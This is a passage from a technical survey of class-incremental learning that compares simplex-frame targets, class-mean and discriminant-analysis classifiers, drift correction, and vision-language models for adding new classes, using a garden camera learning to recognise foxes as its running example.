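| Split CIFAR-100 | 5,600 | 51.8 | 51.8 |

The gap on split MNIST with 100 stored images is no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the 17-point gap on permuted MNIST is far larger. Permuted MNIST has a hundred classes, so 100 stored images is about one per class. One image can hardly keep a trainable weight vector in place, which may be why fixed weights helped so much. With eleven images per class, their advantage shrank to about one point. Fixed weights gave no advantage on CIFAR-100.

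Changing the number of reserved slots had little effect on the fixed frame's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 5,600 stored images, it scored 51.8 per cent with 100 slots and 51.4 with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, it scored 67.4 with 10 slots and 66.8 with 1,000. When the reserved weights were trainable, the CIFAR-100 score fell from 51.8 to 48.6, so unused units can lower accuracy over a long sequence despite the softmax. Extra trainable slots did not noticeably raise accuracy in any of these tests, which gives little support to the idea that early negative examples are useful in themselves.

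### Progressive Neural Collapse

The simplex frame also appears without anyone imposing it. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues described what happens when an ordinary classifier continues training until its error on the training data is close to zero. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means arrange themselves as a simplex frame around their common centre, and the output weights line up with the means. They named this neural collapse. Several research groups then used a frame as a target for continual learning, usually one frame with a fixed number of vertices for the whole sequence. (A vertex is the endpoint of one of the frame's vectors, and serves as the target for one class.)

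Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, object that this requires knowing the total number of classes in advance. Their method, ProNC, starts with a small frame and enlarges it.

1. The network trains on the first group in the ordinary way. The method then computes the class means and finds the simplex frame closest to them, using a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rotations and stretches. The frame thus fits features that the network has already learned.
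2. When a new group arrives, the method adds one new direction per class to the matrix U, each perpendicular to all the existing ones.
3. It inserts the larger U and the new K into the formula for E, which produces a frame with a vertex for every class so far.
4. The network trains on the new images and any stored ones. The error has three parts: the usual softmax error, an alignment term that pulls each feature vector towards its vertex, and a distillation term that keeps the features of each image close to those the previous network gave it.

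To classify an image, the method picks the vertex with the smallest angle to the feature vector. If μ is that vector at length one, e the vertex of its class and μ′ the previous network's version of μ, the full error is

L = L_softmax + λ₁ · ½(e·μ − 1)² + λ₂ · ½(μ′·μ − 1)²

The old vertices move when the frame grows, but they move less as the frame gets larger. When the frame grows from K to K′ vertices, the formula for E gives √((K−1)K′ / (K(K′−1))) as the cosine of the angle between a vertex's old and new positions. Going from 10 classes to 20 turns each old target by about 13 degrees, and going from 90 to 100 turns it by about 2. A camera that starts with two classes and adds two more would have to turn its original targets by 35 degrees.

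On CIFAR-100, split into ten groups of ten classes, with 500 stored images, ProNC reached 48.9 per cent in the class-incremental version. Plain replay scored 22.4, iCaRL 33.3, and an earlier method with a fixed frame 33.8. With no stored images, ProNC still reached 32.3. Some of the paper's results contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that ProNC consistently beats every competitor. For example, on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, the replay method LODE scored 75.9 against 74.0 for ProNC.

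### How close the vertices of a large frame lie

Reserving far more vertices than will be needed avoids having to count classes, but Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the earlier fixed-frame method fell as the frame grew. They attribute this to the vertices of a very large frame lying very close together, so that training pushes the class means towards each other.

The geometry does not support this. Two unit vectors with inner product c are √(2−2c) apart, so the distance between two vertices is

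√(2K/(K−1))

| Vertices K | Angle between two vertices | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 2.00 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 100 | 90.6° | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 90.1° | 1.41 |

The distance between vertices never falls below √2, about 1.41, however large the frame, so the vectors are always at least a right angle apart. A frame with 1,000 vertices has distances only 5 per cent shorter than one with 10. The argument partly holds for the first pair of CIFAR-10 classes, which could be 2.00 apart but are only 1.41 apart in a large frame. But it cannot explain a difference in accuracy at the end of CIFAR-100, because by then ProNC's own frame has 100 vertices and its distances are almost as short as those in a frame with 1,000. The fixed frames of Pernici and colleagues also lost very little accuracy at 1,000 slots.

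Something else must account for most of the measured loss, possibly the frame's starting position. Wang and colleagues ran a version of ProNC that began with a preset frame instead of one fitted to the first classes, then enlarged it as usual. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 48.9 to 45.0 per cent, although the frame had the right number of vertices at every step. Using a fixed frame for the whole sequence lowered accuracy to 33.5 per cent. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, which they tuned for ProNC, may also suit a fixed frame less well. If the classifier can choose reserved vertices at test time, a larger frame also gives it more wrong vertices to choose from.

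Their measurements of the learned features fit this kind of explanation. With the fixed frame, the class means were less well separated than with ProNC, and further from the best possible separation for the classes seen so far. Training may have had trouble bringing the class means to the vertices, even if the vertices themselves were far apart.

### Room in the feature space

A related approach reserves parts of the feature space without counting classes. In *Fresh-CL*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) give their frame as many vectors as the feature space has dimensions, because the total number of classes is unknown. They trained on top of a large, frozen pretrained network, using eleven image collections in turn, including aircraft, flowers and handwritten digits.

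With a single fixed frame, final average accuracy was 53.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 for plain continued training. Zhou and colleagues then gave the network several frames, each with its own trainable projection, a layer that maps the frozen features into a separate space. A small selector network chose the projections for each image, and the most-used projections were frozen after each collection. Accuracy reached 84.4 per cent with eleven frames and 86.5 with the full method, which used 22 frames.

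By their account, the single frame failed because learning to project a new collection onto it spoiled the projection of the earlier ones. This is further evidence that the size of a frame matters less than what happens to the features before they reach it. The test was somewhat easier than usual class-incremental learning, because an additional network predicted which collection each image came from.

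In *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) add a new block of layers to the feature extractor for each group of classes and freeze the old blocks. A trainable layer then maps the features onto a frame that is rebuilt for the current number of classes. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes in the first group. When training on CIFAR-100 began with 50 classes and added ten at a time, final accuracy was 64.7 per cent. When it began with ten, accuracy fell from 91.1 per cent after the first group to 50.5 after the last. Frozen layers trained on few classes provide poor features for later ones, which is a problem for the garden camera because it starts with only two classes.

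### Where the geometry fails

Even a frame with the right number of vertices can leave a network unable to compare classes that it learned at different times. Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, trained ProNC on CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images. Given the correct group of ten classes, it chose the right class for 85.5 per cent of the test images. Without that information it was right for only 41.7 per cent. To locate the errors, Larue counted how often the chosen class at least belonged to the correct group, and split the accuracy into two factors:

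P(correct class) = P(correct group) × P(correct class, given the correct group)

The first factor was 42.8 per cent, so the second was about 97 per cent. Nearly all the errors were confusions between groups. All the vertices are equally far apart, so the frame's layout favours no group. Larue attributes the errors to the features, which no longer cluster equally well around their vertices because the network sees new classes in thousands of images and old ones only through replay and distillation. The problem does not show up on the stored images, because the network had trained on them repeatedly and assigned them to the correct group almost perfectly.

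Larue's correction leaves the trained network unchanged. It estimates how the features moved during the latest training and shifts the old class means accordingly. The new score combines the angle to the vertex with the distance to the shifted mean, measured relative to how widely the stored images of that class scatter. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 49.7 per cent, and the share of images in the correct group rose from 42.8 to 51.4 per cent. For groups of ten classes, the formula gives the original frame score only one eleventh of the weight. The distance alone reached 46.2 per cent, so much of the useful information was in the locations of the classes rather than in the frame.

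Sezer (2026), in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry*, proves that an equiangular tight frame (ETF) cannot grow without moving its old vertices. Any two vertices have an inner product of −1/9 in a frame of ten and −1/10 in a frame of eleven, so at most one old vertex can stay where it is.

Sezer then tried frames in learners that keep a pretrained feature extractor frozen and calculate the output weights with an exact formula, ridge regression. Such a learner can add classes and get the same weights as if it had fitted all the data at once. Its target for each class is normally a list with a 1 in that class's place and 0 everywhere else. If the vertices of a simplex frame replace these lists, the score of class c changes from s_c to

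K/(K−1) · s_c − 1/(K−1) · Σⱼ sⱼ

The first term multiplies all scores by the same positive number and the second is the same for every class, so the order of the scores cannot change. With three classes, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.4, −0.05 and −0.35. The frame changed no answers on CIFAR-100, where both versions reached 68.6 per cent.

That holds if the learner recalculates the targets of all classes whenever the frame grows. When Sezer left the old classes with targets from earlier frames, accuracy fell from 94.8 per cent after the first group to 1.0 per cent after the tenth, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Sezer does not regard this as a fault in ProNC, which uses distillation to deal with moving targets. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, removing the distillation term reduced ProNC's accuracy from 48.9 to 20.0 per cent.

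Equal angles can also be the wrong goal. The fitted weights of similar classes point in similar directions, and when Sezer forced all the angles to be equal, accuracy dropped by about 7 to 11 points in all 40 runs with one of the feature extractors on CIFAR-100. Equal lengths were more useful. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, giving all weight vectors the same length raised average accuracy from 37.5 to 53.5 per cent, and accuracy on the rare classes from 7.2 to 39.2 per cent. With balanced classes, it lowered accuracy by about five points. A new class is usually rare at first, so the unbalanced case is closer to the first week in which a camera photographs foxes.

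### The four assumptions

Reserving output slots requires only an upper limit on the number of classes, not the exact number. A fixed simplex frame can hold at most d+1 classes, where d is the number of feature dimensions. The placeholder method of Bellitto and colleagues needs the number of classes in advance. ProNC does not, but it runs out of perpendicular directions once there are as many classes as feature dimensions.

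All these methods learn new classes from labelled images, but they differ in whether they must be told when new classes are arriving. ProNC has to enlarge its frame before it trains on a new group, and Wang and colleagues list its need for clear boundaries between groups as a limitation. A fixed frame doesn't need to be enlarged, so the model could assign the first photograph labelled "fox" to an empty slot and train on it immediately, along with some replayed photographs of cats and dogs. However, Pernici and colleagues tested their frame only on classes that arrived in groups.

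An empty slot cannot serve as an "unknown" answer. It is trained only on images that should not activate it, and nothing in that training raises its score for a fox. The closed-world assumption therefore remains. The geometry may still help with novelty detection, because Sezer's proof concerns only which class has the highest score. The term that a frame adds is the same for every class but differs from image to image, so it can affect a method that rejects an image when its highest score is too low.

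## One mean per class on a fixed feature extractor

iCaRL classified by class means, but its feature extractor kept changing, so it had to store images and recompute the means from them. If the extractor never changes, the classifier can delete each image after use. For every class it keeps only the average feature vector and the number of images behind it. It classifies new images by iCaRL's rule, known as nearest class mean.

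### Adding a fox to two stored means

When an image with feature vector z and label k arrives, the classifier updates one mean μ_k and one count n_k:

μ_k ← (n_k μ_k + z) / (n_k + 1),  n_k ← n_k + 1

Suppose the garden camera's extractor produces only two numbers per photograph. The cat mean is (2, 6), and the dog mean, from three photographs, is (6, 2). A fourth dog at (10, 2) moves the dog mean to (7, 2). The first photograph of a fox is at (6, 5), which is 3.2 from the dog mean and 4.1 from the cat mean, so the camera classifies it as "dog". Once somebody labels the photograph "fox", the camera stores (6, 5) as the first fox mean. A second labelled fox at (8, 5) moves that mean to (7, 5). A new photograph at (7, 4) is now 1 from the fox mean and 2 from the dog mean, so the camera classifies it as "fox". Adding the fox class has not changed the cat and dog means.

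Some old answers still change. A dog at (6, 4) used to be closest to the dog mean but is now closest to the fox mean. This is not forgetting, because a classifier that received all three classes on the same day would make the same mistake.

A class mean is the sum of that class's feature vectors divided by their count, so it does not depend on the order in which they arrive or on how many other classes exist. The fox mean is the same whether the fox images arrive after the dog images, among them or in several batches. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, ran a class-mean classifier on nine image collections, each divided into groups in two different ways. On every collection, the two final accuracies differed by at most 0.03 percentage points.

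The designer therefore doesn't need to know the number of classes, and nobody has to announce new ones. Like iCaRL, the method still requires labels, and it keeps the closed-world assumption unless the designer adds a distance threshold.

### Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis

Plain distance treats all features alike, although some vary much more than others within a class. Suppose the first number in the camera example has a variance of 1 within each class, while the second depends mostly on the light and has a variance of 9. A photograph at (4, 3) has a squared distance of 10 to the dog mean and 13 to both the cat and fox means, so the plain rule gives "dog". Dividing each squared difference by the variance of its feature changes the distances to 5 for cat, 9.1 for dog and 9.4 for fox, so the answer becomes "cat".

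Linear discriminant analysis does this for all features at once and also takes account of features that vary together. It describes every class as a bell-shaped cloud around its mean and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape, given by one shared covariance matrix Σ. Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, applied a streaming version of this old method to the features of a deep network. For each labelled image, the method updates the class mean as above and the covariance matrix as

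Σ ← (tΣ + Δ) / (t + 1),  Δ = t/(t + 1) · (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ

where t is the number of images so far and μ_k is the class mean before the update. To classify, it computes Λ = [(1 − ε)Σ + εI]⁻¹, with ε = 0.0001 to keep the inverse stable, and picks the class with the highest score

s_k = (Λμ_k)·z − ½ μ_k·Λμ_k

This is a linear output layer whose weights come from a formula instead of gradient training. If Λ is the identity matrix, the rule becomes nearest class mean.

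Hayes and Kanan point out that their covariance depends on the order of classes, because each update compares an image with its class mean at that moment. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (Jučas and Pan, 2026) removes this dependence by keeping only sums, which are the count n_c and feature sum T_c of each class and the matrix M = Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ over all N images. The shared covariance is then (M − Σ_c T_cT_cᵀ/n_c)/N.

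Sharing one covariance matrix across classes saves memory and also improves accuracy. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, far more than can be determined from a few hundred images of one class. Wang and colleagues tested the options on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, origami and other renditions of familiar objects. Accuracy was 74.6 per cent with class means alone, 71.2 per cent when each class had its own covariance, and 81.3 per cent with a blend of nine parts shared to one part individual covariance.

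Hayes and Kanan's main test used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained a feature extractor on 100 classes, froze it, and then streamed the whole collection through their method one image at a time. They measured accuracy relative to a network trained on all the data at once and averaged it over the sequence, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the top five. Their method scored 0.752 and iCaRL 0.692. A later method related to iCaRL, which also stored images and retrained the whole network, scored higher than Hayes and Kanan's, at 0.780, but its accuracy at the end of the sequence was lower. Their method ran in 30 minutes and needed about 1 MB for its covariance matrix, while iCaRL took 62 hours and needed 3 GB for its stored images.

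### When the extractor keeps learning

Layers frozen after training on few classes provide poor features for later ones. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (Bayle, Mermillod and French, 2025) illustrates the reason with a network that has to separate white horses from white unicorns. The horn is enough to tell them apart, so the network need not learn about legs or manes.

But training the extractor on new classes makes the stored means out of date. Suppose training on foxes shifts the features of cats so that their true mean moves from (2, 6) to (4, 6). The camera has deleted its cat photographs and still has (2, 6) on file. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, call the difference between the true mean and the stored one semantic drift. They estimate it from images of the new classes, whose features they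 can compute both before and after training. If image i moved by δᵢ, the estimated drift of an old mean μ is

Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,  wᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²)

where zᵢ is the image's feature vector before training. Images close to the old mean count most, on the assumption that neighbouring features move together. The method adds the estimate to the stored mean.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 200 kinds of birds and 100 kinds of flowers, with each set split into six groups, using an extractor pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy after the last group, in per cent.

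| Feature extractor | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each group, old means left alone | 37.4 | 29.1 |
| Trained on each group, old means corrected | 49.3 | 35.3 |
| Left as it was after ImageNet | 52.1 | 73.6 |
| Trained with elastic weight consolidation, old means corrected | 56.4 | 83.9 |

The correction helped, but training the extractor with the correction alone still gave worse results than not training it at all. Further training improved results only when a penalty also limited how much the weights changed. Later methods estimate the movement in other ways. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), a paper on aligning old and new features, describes several that learn a mapping from old features to new ones and apply it to the stored means. All of them compare the network before and after a round of training, so they work only if the start and end of each round are marked.

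Errors in drift correction can also accumulate. Jučas and Pan tested methods on CIFAR-100 without pretraining or stored images. The best drift-correcting method reached 52.7 per cent accuracy when the classes came in ten groups, but 16.4 per cent when they came one at a time. One method that froze its extractor after the first group also fell, from 41.8 to 15.0 per cent.

Their own extractor is a network with random weights that never trains on any images. It scans image patches in four directions, and discriminant analysis then classifies the resulting features. This method reached 45.3 per cent however the classes were divided. Plain class means on the same features reached only 15.0 per cent, so the shared covariance used in discriminant analysis matters a great deal when the features are poor. The random network's design also matters, since it can suit photographs even without training.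 ResNet-18, a common design, reached 31.0 per cent when used in its place, also with random weights.

### How much pretraining contributes

Most work with class means uses an extractor pretrained on a large image collection. Bayle and colleagues tested this approach with almost no continual learning method added, storing one mean per class from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 77.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 53.5 on CIFAR-100 and 65.7 on CORe50, a collection of video frames of household objects. DSDM, a more elaborate memory system with the same extractor, scored 76.0, 63.3 and 57.6 respectively.

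*Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) applied streaming discriminant analysis directly to pixels. Its accuracy was 87.3 per cent on handwritten digits but 38.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, about half of what plain class means achieve on ImageNet features. Bayle and colleagues conclude that the extractor accounts for much of the success of such systems. DSDM's lead of almost ten points on CIFAR-100 shows that the method applied to the extracted features also matters.

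Stronger extractors raise the scores further without any change in how the classifier learns. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a transformer, a newer type of network, trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Nearest class mean then scored 83.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.8 per cent for L2P, a method that learns additional inputs to steer the same transformer. On ImageNet-R, nearest class mean scored 55.6 per cent and L2P scored 61.6 per cent.

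### Random images that the features cannot separate

Bayle and colleagues then looked for classes on which a pretrained extractor would fail. They generated a random 32 by 32 pixel pattern v, repeated in all three colour channels, and 50,000 images of random noise. An image x belongs to class 1 if v·x is positive and to class 0 otherwise, so the classes are separated by a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the space of possible images in two.

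A convolutional network trained on the raw images reached about 81 per cent accuracy. A small network trained on the ResNet-18 features stayed close to chance, 50 per cent, even on its training images. Forgetting cannot explain the failure, because the experiment involved no continual learning. The extractor had removed the information the classifier needed.

Nearest class mean can handle this problem on raw pixels. The average image of class 1 is a faint copy of v, and that of class 0 is its negative. With 20,000 training images per class, a short calculation gives an accuracy of about 89 per cent. The method would therefore do well on the raw pixels of this noise, although it does badly on those of photographs. With pretrained features, it does well on photographs and badly on the noise.

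### Storing patches and training later

Bayle and colleagues instead propose the Online Patch Redundancy Eliminator (OPRE), which stores the images themselves in compressed form and delays learning features until somebody needs an answer.

1. It rounds every pixel value to one of six levels and cuts each image of 32 by 32 pixels into 64 patches of 4 by 4.
2. It compares each patch with all the patches stored so far. If a stored patch lies within a distance of 0.4, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the method discards the new patch and records the number of the stored one. Otherwise it stores the new patch.
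3. At test time it rebuilds the images from the patches and trains a new convolutional network on all of them.

One level is a step of 0.2, so two patches count as the same only if at most three of their 48 values differ, each by a single level. Even with this strict threshold, the method discarded 43 per cent of all patches on CIFAR-10, such as similar pieces of blue sky.

| What the system keeps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Memory |
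|---|---|---|---|
| All images, uncompressed | 93.9% | 74.3% | 194 MB |
| OPRE patches | 89.7% | 64.0% | 83 MB |
| Random whole images, same memory | 86.9% | 56.6% | 83 MB |
| Class means on ImageNet features | 77.2% | 53.5% | about 45 MB |

The memory figures include about 41 MB for the network that trains at test time, or 45 MB for the pretrained extractor. Patches score about three points higher on CIFAR-10 and seven points higher on CIFAR-100 than random whole images with the same memory and training. On the random noise, OPRE found no redundant patches and kept them all, and the new network reached 79 per cent.

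OPRE avoids forgetting as companies already do, by retraining from scratch on old and new data together. With OPRE, the garden camera would need to train a network of ten million weights before it could use its first fox photograph, whereas a class mean is ready immediately. OPRE's storage also grows with every image, and searching the stored patches gets slower as they accumulate. One hundred class means of 512 numbers each need only 0.2 MB beyond the extractor. Privacy rules that forbid keeping photographs probably also forbid keeping patches from which the photographs can be rebuilt.

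### Is pretraining an assumption about future classes?

A frozen extractor works only if the features that separate future classes resemble those that separated the pretraining classes. Papers rarely say so, but *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (2024), which combines class means with a shared covariance, lists this as its main limitation.

The obvious reply is that photographs of real things share edges, textures and shapes, so a network can learn useful features without having seen the future classes. A garden camera will not have to sort noise by a hidden pattern. Several of the experiments above support this reply. In Hayes and Kanan's tests, an extractor trained on only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was enough to beat iCaRL. Yu and colleagues repeated their bird experiment with an extractor trained on ImageNet without the birds, and the results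 hardly changed.

In benchmarks, however, pretraining often helps more than shared structure alone would explain, because the supposedly new classes were in the pretraining data. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this overlap. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 389 were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or another common test collection. ImageNet also contains several kinds of fox, so a camera maker who downloads an ImageNet extractor gets one that has already learned to recognise the supposedly new animal. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *CLDyB*. They searched for harder sequences of tasks and found some on which current methods tend to do poorly.

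In recent results, accuracy also varies widely among realistic classes. Wang and colleagues computed class means from the image features of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. Final accuracy was 87.4 per cent for car models, 85.5 for dishes and 76.6 for CIFAR-100, but 47.9 for aircraft types and 40.1 for ObjectNet, a collection designed to avoid the usual biases of object photographs. Adding covariances and text descriptions of the classes raised the last two to 64.6 and 49.2. The extractor's features evidently suit some future classes much better than others, and the designer cannot tell which from the class-mean rule.

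Larger extractors may narrow these gaps. *DINOv3* (2025), a network of seven billion weights that learned from images without labels, reaches 96.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 88.2 per cent on aircraft types with its features frozen. Those scores come from a linear layer trained on all classes together, so they don't show how accurate class means would be with the same features. But a continual learner can get close to the accuracy of such a layer. The ridge regression that Sezer used matches joint training of the same layer, and *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) describes other methods of this kind. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for discriminant analysis, where an ensemble that first expanded the features matched joint training, while class means stayed well below it.

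Pretraining therefore assumes that future classes will differ in ways the extractor has learned to detect, which is a much weaker assumption than a list of those classes. It very likely holds for animals in daylight photographs. The noise experiment does little to undermine it, because the experiment shows that failures exist but not how often they would occur with a real camera. A better test would use images that a deployed system might plausibly receive but that its extractor has rarely seen, such as infrared images of the same garden at night.

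## Classes given as words to a vision-language model

Computing a class mean requires at least one labelled photograph. A vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, needs no photograph because it computes a vector for a class from the class's name. The maker of the garden camera could add foxes by typing the word "fox".

### From captions to a classifier

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, whose image features were used to compute class means in the previous section. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, and another turns each caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption, about 1.07 billion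 combinations, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training raises the similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of all the others.

To classify an image, the user writes a list of class names, often inside a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". If v is the vector of the image and tₖ the vector of the k-th name, the probability of that class is

pₖ = exp(τ cos(v, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(v, tⱼ))

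where τ is a factor learned in training, with a maximum of 100. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.22 with "cat" and 0.25 with "dog". With τ at 100, the answer is "dog" with 95 per cent confidence. If the maker adds "fox" and its similarity is 0.30, the answer becomes "fox" with 99 per cent confidence.

As with class means, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" stay the same, so there is no forgetting, although a few old answers may change. On ImageNet, CLIP was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

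This approach doesn't require knowing the number of classes in advance, and each class needs only a name instead of labelled images. But someone still has to notice when a new class appears, such as foxes, and add its name to the list. The model can only assign images to classes on that list.

### The list of names as a closed set

CLIP's captions cover an enormous range of things, so its confidence might drop when none of the listed names fits. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP and five similar models on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. They ran every image twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run is wrong by design, so each model made 50,000 errors. The experiment measures whether low confidence reveals these errors.

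A vision-language model's confidence only partly separates images it classifies correctly from images whose class name is missing from its list. Depending on the model, a correctly classified image had a 79 to 84 per cent chance of getting higher confidence than one whose class name was missing. Pearce and colleagues found values in the same range for ordinary classifiers, so training on internet captions brought no obvious advantage.

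Miller and colleagues also tested rejecting answers below a confidence threshold. When the threshold kept 95 per cent of the correct answers, only about half of all accepted answers were correct. When it was strict enough that 95 per cent of accepted answers were correct, it rejected nearly nine in ten correct answers or more. These figures depend on the test's equal mix of listed and unlisted classes. For LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six models, the first threshold accepted answers for about 53 per cent of the images of unlisted classes. If only one photograph in ten showed an unlisted animal, the accepted answers would include about 7 errors of this kind for every 93 correct ones, but the model would still give a wrong name to about half of the unlisted animals.

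Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the test images of 625 ImageNet classes and marked every object that belongs to an ImageNet class. Their counts imply that about 44 per cent of these images have a correct label other than the original one. For those images, the shortened list still contained a correct label. Nobody has counted how often the models chose it, so the experiment exaggerates the problem by an unknown amount.

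One remedy is to add entries to the list that stand for "none of these". Miller and colleagues added random strings such as "braxl" and treated an image as unknown if one of them was its closest match. With 2,500 random strings, the ImageBind model's errors fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on listed classes fell from 76.8 to 68.4 per cent. They also tried adding nouns related to the ImageNet classes, but accuracy and the detection of unlisted classes both got worse as the list grew, so listing every noun in the dictionary is unlikely to help.

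### Names that mean little to the model

Adding a class by name works only if the model has learned from its training captions what the name refers to. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared a model's accuracy on different concepts with how often each occurs in the pretraining data. Accuracy was much lower for concepts that never occurred, and equal gains in accuracy required exponentially more examples. For instance, if increasing the examples from 100 to 1,000 raises accuracy by some amount, raising it by the same amount again requires increasing them to about 10,000.

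A few labelled images can help when a vision-language model matches a class name poorly to images. Tip-Adapter adds to each name's score the similarity between the new image and stored images of that class. *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026) tests it on ten image collections. With 16 stored images per class, average accuracy rose from 62.6 to 70.1 per cent for a small version of CLIP and from 72.9 to 79.8 per cent for a larger one. The networks did not change, so this method also avoids forgetting, but it brings back the need for labelled images.

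### Teaching a detector 114 new names

The alternative is to train the model on the new names, which could damage its existing knowledge. *COVD* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this with LLMDet, an open-vocabulary object detector, which takes a list of names and draws a labelled box around each matching object in an image.

They collected 114 classes that existing models recognised badly and divided them into seven groups, which the detector learned one after another. Many of the names are scientific or come from other languages. The okapi appears as "Okapia Johnstoni", for example, and two of the Chinese vessels are "You" and "He", which usually mean something else in an English caption. In each round the detector could train only on images of the current group, with boxes and names supplied. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on three sets of classes:

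- the new classes from the current round;
- the new classes from earlier rounds;
- the everyday classes of COCO, a standard detection benchmark, as a measure of what the detector knew originally.

Their own method, NoIn-Det, changes only the part of the detector that processes text. Each round works as follows.

1. The method freezes the visual part and keeps a copy of the text part from before the round.
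2. It trains the last four layers of the text network, and the layer that follows them, to bring the vector of each new name close to the vectors of the objects it describes.
3. Meanwhile it runs 100 common names and all the names from earlier rounds through both the old copy and the current text part. One penalty, 1 − cos(e, e′), keeps the current vector e of each name close to its old vector e′. Another preserves the similarities between names.
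4. It estimates how sensitive the old names' vectors are to each trainable weight, and blocks changes to the more sensitive half of the weights.

The last step has the same purpose as elastic weight consolidation, but it prevents any change to important weights. The method stores the names of old classes but none of their images.

The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well the detector names objects and fits boxes around them.

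| Classes | Before training | After their own round | After all seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 54.4 | – | 41.7 |
| Animals | 5.9 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Clothing | 10.7 | 47.1 | 18.2 |
| Weapons | 27.1 | 71.0 | 31.1 |
| Food | 9.5 | 72.8 | 43.2 |
| Instruments | 31.3 | 62.5 | 35.7 |
| Plants | 3.5 | 69.6 | 63.7 |
| Vessels | 4.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 |

The detector learned the animals without changes to its visual part. Evidently, it could already tell them apart but had not connected them to their names. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for keeping the visual part frozen.

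Forgetting was still severe. By the end, NoIn-Det's scores for weapons and instruments were only about four points higher than before any training, and its COCO score had dropped by 12.7 points. Five of the six competing methods did much worse on COCO, ending between 17.7 and 32.7. The sixth, KeepLoRA, kept a COCO score of 43.8 but learned almost nothing. Its average over all eight sets of classes was 16.5, compared with 18.3 for the untrained detector and 44.3 for NoIn-Det.

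The number of trainable layers controls much of this trade-off. With no trainable layers in the text network, the COCO score stayed at 50.2, but the vessels score reached only 7.4. With all twelve trainable, the COCO score fell to 20.3. Training on all seven groups a second time raised NoIn-Det's average to 55.1, but required the old training images again. Training a detector this way requires labelled images and a clear start and end for each round, neither of which is needed to add a word that the model already understands.

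### Naming without a list

Large multimodal models, language models that also accept images, do not need a list of class names. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them by asking "What type of object is in this image?" and letting them answer freely. The images came from ten collections, ranging from everyday objects to types of aircraft.

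Free answers are hard to mark, because "sofa" is a correct answer for a photograph labelled "couch". Conti and colleagues used four measures:

- Text inclusion is 1 if the answer contains the label word for word, and 0 otherwise. It rejects "sofa" for "couch", and accepts "trash can" for "can".
- Llama inclusion is also 1 or 0, but a small language model, Llama 3.2, judges whether the answer agrees with the label.
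- Semantic similarity is the cosine between a vector for the whole answer and a vector for the label.
- Concept similarity splits the answer into parts and uses the part closest to the label, so that a long sentence around the right word does no harm. If g turns text into a vector, the score for answer a and label y is the largest value of cos(g(p), g(y)) over all parts p of a.

Scores depend heavily on the measure. On everyday objects and scenes, the best model scored 79 per cent by the judge and 46 per cent by text inclusion. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports text inclusion of only 8 to 14 per cent for seven general-purpose models, averaged over collections of aircraft, birds, cars, dogs, flowers and pets. The judge, by contrast, can be too lenient. On car and aircraft types, it approved 77 per cent of one model's answers, although none contained the label and the model had the lowest concept similarity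 of all 13. Answers such as "car" and "airplane" would produce this pattern, but they don't identify the type.

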